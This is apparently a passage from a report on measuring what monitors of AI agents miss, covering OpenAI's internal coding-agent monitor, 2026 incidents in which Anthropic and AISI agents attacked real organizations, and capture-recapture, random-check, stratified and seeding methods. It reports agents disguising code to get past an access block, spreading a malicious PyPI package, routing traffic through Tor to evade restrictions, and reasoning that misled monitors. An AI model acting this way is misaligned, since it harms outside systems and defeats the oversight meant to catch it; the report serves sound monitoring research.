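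## Records from monitoring in use, and ways to estimate what it misses

Researchers who test a monitor know which transcripts are bad, but a company that monitors its own AI agents usually doesn't. Its records show what the monitor flagged, how staff judged those flags, and any bad behavior that someone happened to notice in another way. To estimate what the monitor missed, someone has to search again, and the second search can also miss bad behavior.

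### OpenAI's coding agents

OpenAI's March 2026 account of its internal coding agents is one of the few public records of this kind. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes how the monitor works. After an agent finishes a session, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning and the commands it ran. Within 30 minutes it assigns a category and a severity, and sends suspicious sessions to staff. The monitor covers all but 0.1% of the traffic.

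The monitor can catch behavior that an agent has disguised. One agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried to get around it by obscuring suspicious content and assembling code in small steps, so that no single step looked like a problem. OpenAI found that its instructions had encouraged this, and similar incidents became rarer after it rewrote the instructions.

OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 moderate alerts in tens of millions of sessions, or fewer than one per 10,000, and none of the highest severity outside deliberate tests. The researchers who used an AI grader on public coding sessions found severe monitor evasion, such as switching off a required review without permission, in 1.9% of them. The agents, tasks and definitions all differed, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI's monitor missed anything. But the number of alerts depends on how OpenAI defines bad behavior and how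 much the monitor misses, as well as on how the agents behave.

According to Tarre, OpenAI says it can't yet confidently measure how much its monitor misses in open-ended real traffic without more targeted tests. It claims that the monitor has been useful and has found incidents that people would probably have overlooked, and the record supports this.

The most favorable evidence about what the monitor misses is that it had flagged every interaction employees reported. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research organization GovAI, argues that outsiders learn little from this if employees catch only obvious misbehavior. The 12 employee reports in the earlier example of 10,000 transcripts had the same weakness.

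In an online discussion, a commenter raised a similar objection, asking how OpenAI tested the monitor against attacks designed to evade it. One of the OpenAI researchers behind the monitor replied that a model would first have to come up with such an attack, and that the monitor should detect the planning because OpenAI's models seemed unable to control what their written reasoning revealed. The researcher added that deliberately attacking the monitor and trying to train models to obscure their reasoning were high priorities.

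This is a reasonable argument for expecting few misses of one kind without relying on the record of catches. But it assumes that models will keep writing down their plans, and AISI has reported that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor. It also doesn't cover an agent that causes harm while reasoning that no harm is possible, which is roughly what happened in the most serious of Anthropic's incidents that summer.

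### How the incidents of 2026 came to light

In July 2026, Anthropic and AISI each learned that AI agents had attacked real targets during security tests. No monitor at either organization caught the attacks while the tests were running.

On July 21, OpenAI announced that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The announcement prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its own tests two days later, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Among 141,006 runs, Anthropic found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which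 programmers install most Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

The earliest of these attacks dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations, and neither had detected the intrusion. Before the review, a lack of complaints would therefore have been poor evidence that Claude had not broken into any company's systems, because a company can't complain about an intrusion it hasn't noticed.

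The review itself missed an incident. In September, Anthropic explained that it had used an AI agent to find the transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, and that the agent had overlooked some. Staff found the missing transcripts in August while gathering material to share with METR. These contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

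Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude to examine. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe or worse. A search that caught only half of such incidents would have found all four 6% of the time, so this is fairly good evidence that few others of the same kind remain. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic hadn't already known what the four looked like when it designed the search. The first scan also set aside about 98% of the transcripts because they showed no sign of internet access, so the search provides little evidence about misconduct that doesn't involve the internet.

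Anthropic also changed its interpretation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. For the September assessment, researchers reran the models from points inside the transcripts with the evidence altered. When they made it clearer that the PyPI attack was affecting real systems, Mythos 5 mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behavior to biased reasoning and recklessness, and says it shouldn't have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. So a reviewer can read the worst part of the right transcript and still judge the behavior too leniently, and reading more transcripts in the same way wouldn't have corrected that.

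At AISI, an alert did go off, but it came from a system built for another purpose. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed data leaving a test machine on July 28 through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The alert led staff to a run in which an agent had submitted malicious code to a public software project. They then reviewed all 122 runs of the evaluation, using automated scans and expert reading, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them.

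The later review therefore found bad behavior that the original alert had not pointed to. One run in ten is not a fair estimate of the detection rate, since the security system wasn't built to watch agents and most of the actions belonged to one connected line of activity. Still, the discovery depended on the agent's use of Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, which hosted the project. If the agent had used an ordinary connection, the first warning might have come from outside AISI, perhaps from the project's maintainer, who had refused the code. AISI has since begun auditing its past evaluations for similar behavior that nobody noticed.

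Both reviews began because someone had found an incident. Organizations that haven't found one have less reason to look back, so published reviews probably come disproportionately from organizations that had incidents to find. But an organization with no reviews and no known incidents may have missed more.

### Public failures that raised no alert

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) collects 36 failures of automated systems from court documents, regulators' filings, news reports and other public sources. In 19 of them (53%), no alert fired, and people learned of the problem from an audit, a manual review or a complaint. The collection includes a New York lawyer's brief that cited six court cases ChatGPT had invented. The brief looked like ordinary legal writing until somebody tried to find the cases.

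The 19 silent failures include five failures of evaluation systems themselves, which Bajaj treats as silent by definition. Excluding those, 14 of 31 failures (45%) raised no alert. The share of silent failures varied a lot between categories, although the numbers are small. All four infrastructure failures, such as outages, came to light through ordinary monitoring or soon afterwards, while 8 of the 13 failures of safety or legal compliance were silent. Bajaj decided which failures counted as silent. A second person independently labeled 20 of the failures, but only by category, not by whether they were silent.

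The 53% figure describes only the collected cases and shouldn't be read as the share of all failures that monitors miss. When an alert stops a failure within minutes, the case rarely reaches a court or a newspaper, which makes silent failures look more common than they are. But failures that nobody has discovered can't be in the collection, which has the opposite effect. Most of the cases were also severe, and at least one, the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, dates from 1999 and has little in common with a language model.

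### Estimating a total from the overlap of two searches

Ecologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake without draining it. They catch 100 fish, mark them and put them back. Later they catch another 100 and find that 20 have marks. The first catch seems to have taken about a fifth of the fish in the lake, so there are about 500. This method is called capture-recapture, and the same reasoning works for any two searches:

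estimated total = (number found by the first search × number found by the second) / number found by both

In the example of 10,000 transcripts, the monitor found 40 bad ones and employees found 12, all of which the monitor had also flagged. The estimated total is 40 × 12 / 12 = 40, which would mean that the monitor missed nothing, but there were actually 100 bad transcripts.

The formula assumes that being found by one search doesn't make a case more likely to be found by the other. The employees' reports break this assumption because employees and the monitor are both more likely to find blatant cases. If employees had instead found 30 of the 100 bad transcripts without favoring blatant ones, the monitor would have flagged about 12 of those 30, and the estimate would have been 40 × 30 / 12 = 100, the true number.

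The error can be large even when both searches find some subtle cases. Suppose 40 of the bad transcripts are blatant and 60 are subtle, and the monitor and a second search work independently within each group.

| | Blatant | Subtle | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad transcripts | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Found by the monitor | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| Found by the second search | 20 | 3 | 23 |
| Found by both, on average | 17 | 0.3 | 17.3 |
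| Estimated total | 40 | 60 | 53 |

Pooling the two groups gives an estimate of 53, just over half the true number. Estimating each group separately and adding the results gives the correct total of 100. This method would often fail in practice, because about three times in four the two searches would share no subtle cases, and the formula would then divide by zero. A team also has to know which cases are subtle, which is easier to judge after someone has found them.

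The same thing could happen with real auditors. In the experiment on sabotaged research, all five auditors of one record at least partly identified the same major flaw and missed the other two. Comparing any two of their reports gives an estimate of 1 × 1 / 1 = 1 major flaw, when there were three.

A company that runs several monitors over the same traffic could compare their catches in this way. The OpenAI researcher said in the same discussion that different monitors, including older models, read every session several times. The overlap in what they catch might be informative if the monitors have different weaknesses. But similar models often make the same mistakes. For example, 14 AI models all missed the same quarter of a set of invalid labels. AISI's network alert came from a more promising kind of second search, because it depended on where the data was going, not on how the agent's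 reasoning sounded.

Red teams that test the same model separately could also compare their findings. A single red-team report mostly describes attacks that worked, so it gives little indication of what the team missed. The incidents of July 2026 come close to such a comparison. Anthropic and AISI both gave Claude Mythos 5 security tasks, and both found that it had tried to spread malicious code through open-source software. This is good evidence that the behavior wasn't a quirk of one test. But both had put the model in much the same position, with a hacking task and an internet connection, so the shared finding is weak evidence that there is little else to find.

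The formula will instead give far too high a total if two red teams agree beforehand that one will test for cyberattacks and the other for manipulation, because their lists will hardly overlap.

### Checking passed cases at random

A random check of passed transcripts doesn't need a second detector, and it gives subtle misses the same chance of selection as blatant ones. But because misses are usually rare, the check can find few or none. In the example, 60 of the 9,861 passed transcripts are bad. Staff who read 300 passed transcripts at random would find about two bad ones on average, but about 16% of the time they would find none.

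Finding no misses in a random sample limits how many there can be. If a share *p* of the passed transcripts are bad, the chance of finding none in *n* random checks is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n* (the rule of three). With 300 checks and no misses, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 1%, or 99 of the passed transcripts. The monitor caught 40, so its detection rate could still be as low as 29%. To rule out a detection rate below 80% with the same confidence, staff would have to read about 2,400 passed transcripts and find no misses.

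The rarer bad behavior is, the more passed sessions staff must read to find what a monitor missed. Suppose that a company's monitor reads 20 million sessions, catches 500 bad ones and misses another 500. About one in 40,000 of the sessions it passed is then bad. Staff could read 10,000 of those at random and still have a 78% chance of finding no misses, even though the monitor missed half of the bad sessions. To find three on average, they would have to read 120,000. If OpenAI's numbers are anything like these, it is unsurprising that the company says it can't yet measure its misses confidently. Tarre also reports that the company shows people only the sessions that appear problematic, partly to limit how much of the traffic they read. A random check would need an exception to that policy.

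Staff can estimate misses more precisely in the same reading time by reading a larger share of some groups of passed transcripts than of others, then weighting the results by the size of each group. Statisticians call this stratified sampling. Suppose that 900 of the 9,861 passed transcripts had suspicion scores just below the threshold, and that these contain 45 of the 60 misses. If staff read 200 of the 900 and 100 of the rest, they will find about 10 misses in the first group. Because they read 200 of the 900, each miss they find represents 4.5 in the group, so they will estimate about 45 misses there. This estimate is much less uncertain than one based on only one or two misses.

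The monitor scored the remaining 15 misses as harmless, and 100 checks will find none of them about 85% of the time. Staff would then estimate a detection rate of 47%, slightly above the true 40%. The other 15% of the time, they will usually find one, count it as about 90 misses and estimate a detection rate of 23%. The method is right on average, but the misses that the monitor scored as harmless remain the hardest to count.

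Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, used a check of this kind on AI graders. They took real coding sessions, cut each one off partway and had an AI model continue it in the role of the user. The continuation put the coding agent in a situation where it might overstep, such as one where its own password failed and a colleague's was in a nearby file. Each of the three situations had a separate AI grader, which decided whether the agent had overstepped.

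To check the graders, a person reviewed ten audits for each one without seeing its verdicts. The grader had flagged four of the ten and passed three, and the other three were borderline. Lim and Neo weighted the results to represent all the audits and estimated that every grader had a detection rate of 100%.

Including passed cases and hiding the verdicts were both good choices, and many teams do neither. But the check included very few passed cases. The grader that looked for borrowed passwords flagged about ten of 300 audits. If 5% of the other 290 were misses, three random checks would find none of them 86% of the time, and the weighted estimate of the detection rate would then be 100% when the true rate was about 40%. Even if the grader had also passed all three borderline audits, six checks would find no misses about 74% of the time. The check's results could therefore have come from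 excellent graders or from fairly poor ones.

### Planting cases in live traffic

When bad behavior is too rare for random checks, a company can use seeding, in which testers mix synthetic bad transcripts into the monitor's normal work and count how many it flags. If the monitor in the example flagged 45 of 50 seeds, its detection rate would appear to be 90%. The team could then divide its 40 real catches by 0.9 and estimate that there were about 44 bad transcripts. The example actually has 100, so the seeds must have been easier to catch than the real cases.

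This is capture-recapture with a list written by the testers in place of the second search, and it fails for the same reason when the items on that list are too obvious. Tests with planted flaws generally have this weakness, but it matters more here because a company may use the result to decide whether its monitoring is good enough. GovAI says that estimates from synthetic attacks are informative only if the attacks resemble real ones. In one such test, according to Tarre, OpenAI's latest monitor scored perfectly at catching an agent that tried to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI noted that the task was easier in several respects than monitoring real use.

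GovAI also criticizes how companies report the results. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but later filters can discard a flagged transcript before anybody reads it. Suppose a monitor flags 45 of 50 synthetic attacks, a filter drops 15 of those, and reviewers recognize 24 of the other 30 as serious. The monitor's detection rate is 90%, but the whole process catches only 48%. GovAI therefore asks companies to report how many synthetic attacks reach a person and how many of those the person escalates. It also wants to know what share of each kind of use the monitors cover and how long detection takes.

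AISI ran a simple version of this test. It let AI agents search for security weaknesses in a copy of its own systems with exactly the same defenses. AISI reports that one basic commercial alerting system didn't flag any of the agents' activity as a security event. AISI could count this as a miss because it knew the agents were there. In ordinary use, the lack of alerts would have suggested that nothing had happened. The result applies only to that one product, and AISI also runs a more advanced monitoring system.

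Continuation audits suggest a way to make seeds look more like real traffic. Lim and Neo had an AI judge compare transcripts in pairs and pick the more realistic one. The judge picked their continuations over other real sessions 42% of the time, and picked the real sessions that the continuations had started from 43% of the time, so the continuations looked about as real as their sources. For scenarios that an AI model had built from scratch, the rate was only 29%. The comparison used ten source sessions, and the judge was the same model that had written the continuations. Somebody also still has to decide which bad behavior to plant, so a realistic setting doesn't make the mix of cases realistic.

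Past misses can serve as seeded test cases that nobody has to invent. Anthropic ran the transcripts of the three incidents it had studied most closely through several newer safeguards. Live monitors that can block an action caught the behavior reliably. A set of monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards caught two of the incidents but would have missed the PyPI attack, which worried Anthropic most. Mythos 5 had repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation, which led the monitors to treat the attack as harming nobody.

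This is relevant to the OpenAI researcher's reply about models that plan an attack in writing, because the monitor could read all of Mythos 5's reasoning and the reasoning misled it. Three incidents are far too few to give a detection rate, but they test something that invented seeds might well leave out. The search that found them also didn't depend on these monitors, so the test avoids the circularity of judging a monitor by what it has already caught.

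### What the reviewer counts as an error

All of these methods need somebody to decide whether a case is bad, and reasonable people can disagree widely about what counts. One of the graders in the continuation audits looked for agents that changed files when the user had only asked a question. The human reviewer rejected its flag in three of ten cases, which put its precision at 55% after weighting. In all three, the agent had edited only comments or documentation, which the reviewer considered too minor to count. Lim and Neo sided with the grader because its written instructions covered any edit.

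Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, measured how much the standard for counting an error matters in a different field. They studied AI scribes, which write up a doctor's notes from a recording or transcript of the consultation. Three commercial products produced 565 notes on 142 consultations. An AI model searched the notes and proposed 5,898 errors it considered important. Two AI models then tried to refute each one, with a third to break ties, and 618 survived. By this count, 31% of the notes contained at least one error.

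The researchers then gave a sample of the proposed errors to one of the reviewing models twice, changing only its instructions. The model confirmed 9.3% of them when told to reject any error it could defensibly refute, and 79.0% when given lenient instructions. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a confirmed error.

Two clinicians checked the results without knowing which errors the models had confirmed. Between them they upheld 32 of 33 confirmed errors, so precision was high. They also judged all 13 of the rejected errors they saw to be real, which a team that checked only confirmed errors would have missed. The models had often rejected errors as immaterial or as normal practice in medical notes, so in a sense they were following a strict rule correctly. The 13 also came from rejections that the models had rated as important, so the result cannot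 be extrapolated to the thousands of other rejections.

The strict standard may also have affected which kinds of error appear in the results. The confirmed errors were concentrated in allergy and medication information, invented patient identities, and physical examinations that the scribes recorded for telephone consultations. Some of these are easy to confirm from a transcript, since a doctor can't physically examine a patient by phone. It is harder to prove that a scribe should have included something it left out. Omissions made up 23% of the confirmed errors, compared with between 54% and 86% in earlier human audits, and Fox and colleagues think differences in method alone could produce a gap of that size.

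The notes weren't a random sample of medical practice either. Many of the consultations used actors as patients, the researchers wrote 40 of them, and none came from a working clinic. The instructions are more useful to a monitoring team, because if reviewers apply a stricter standard for what counts as a miss than they did last year, the team will find fewer misses even if the monitor hasn't improved. Fox and colleagues published their prompts and model versions along with the error rate so that anyone who repeats the count can apply the same standard.
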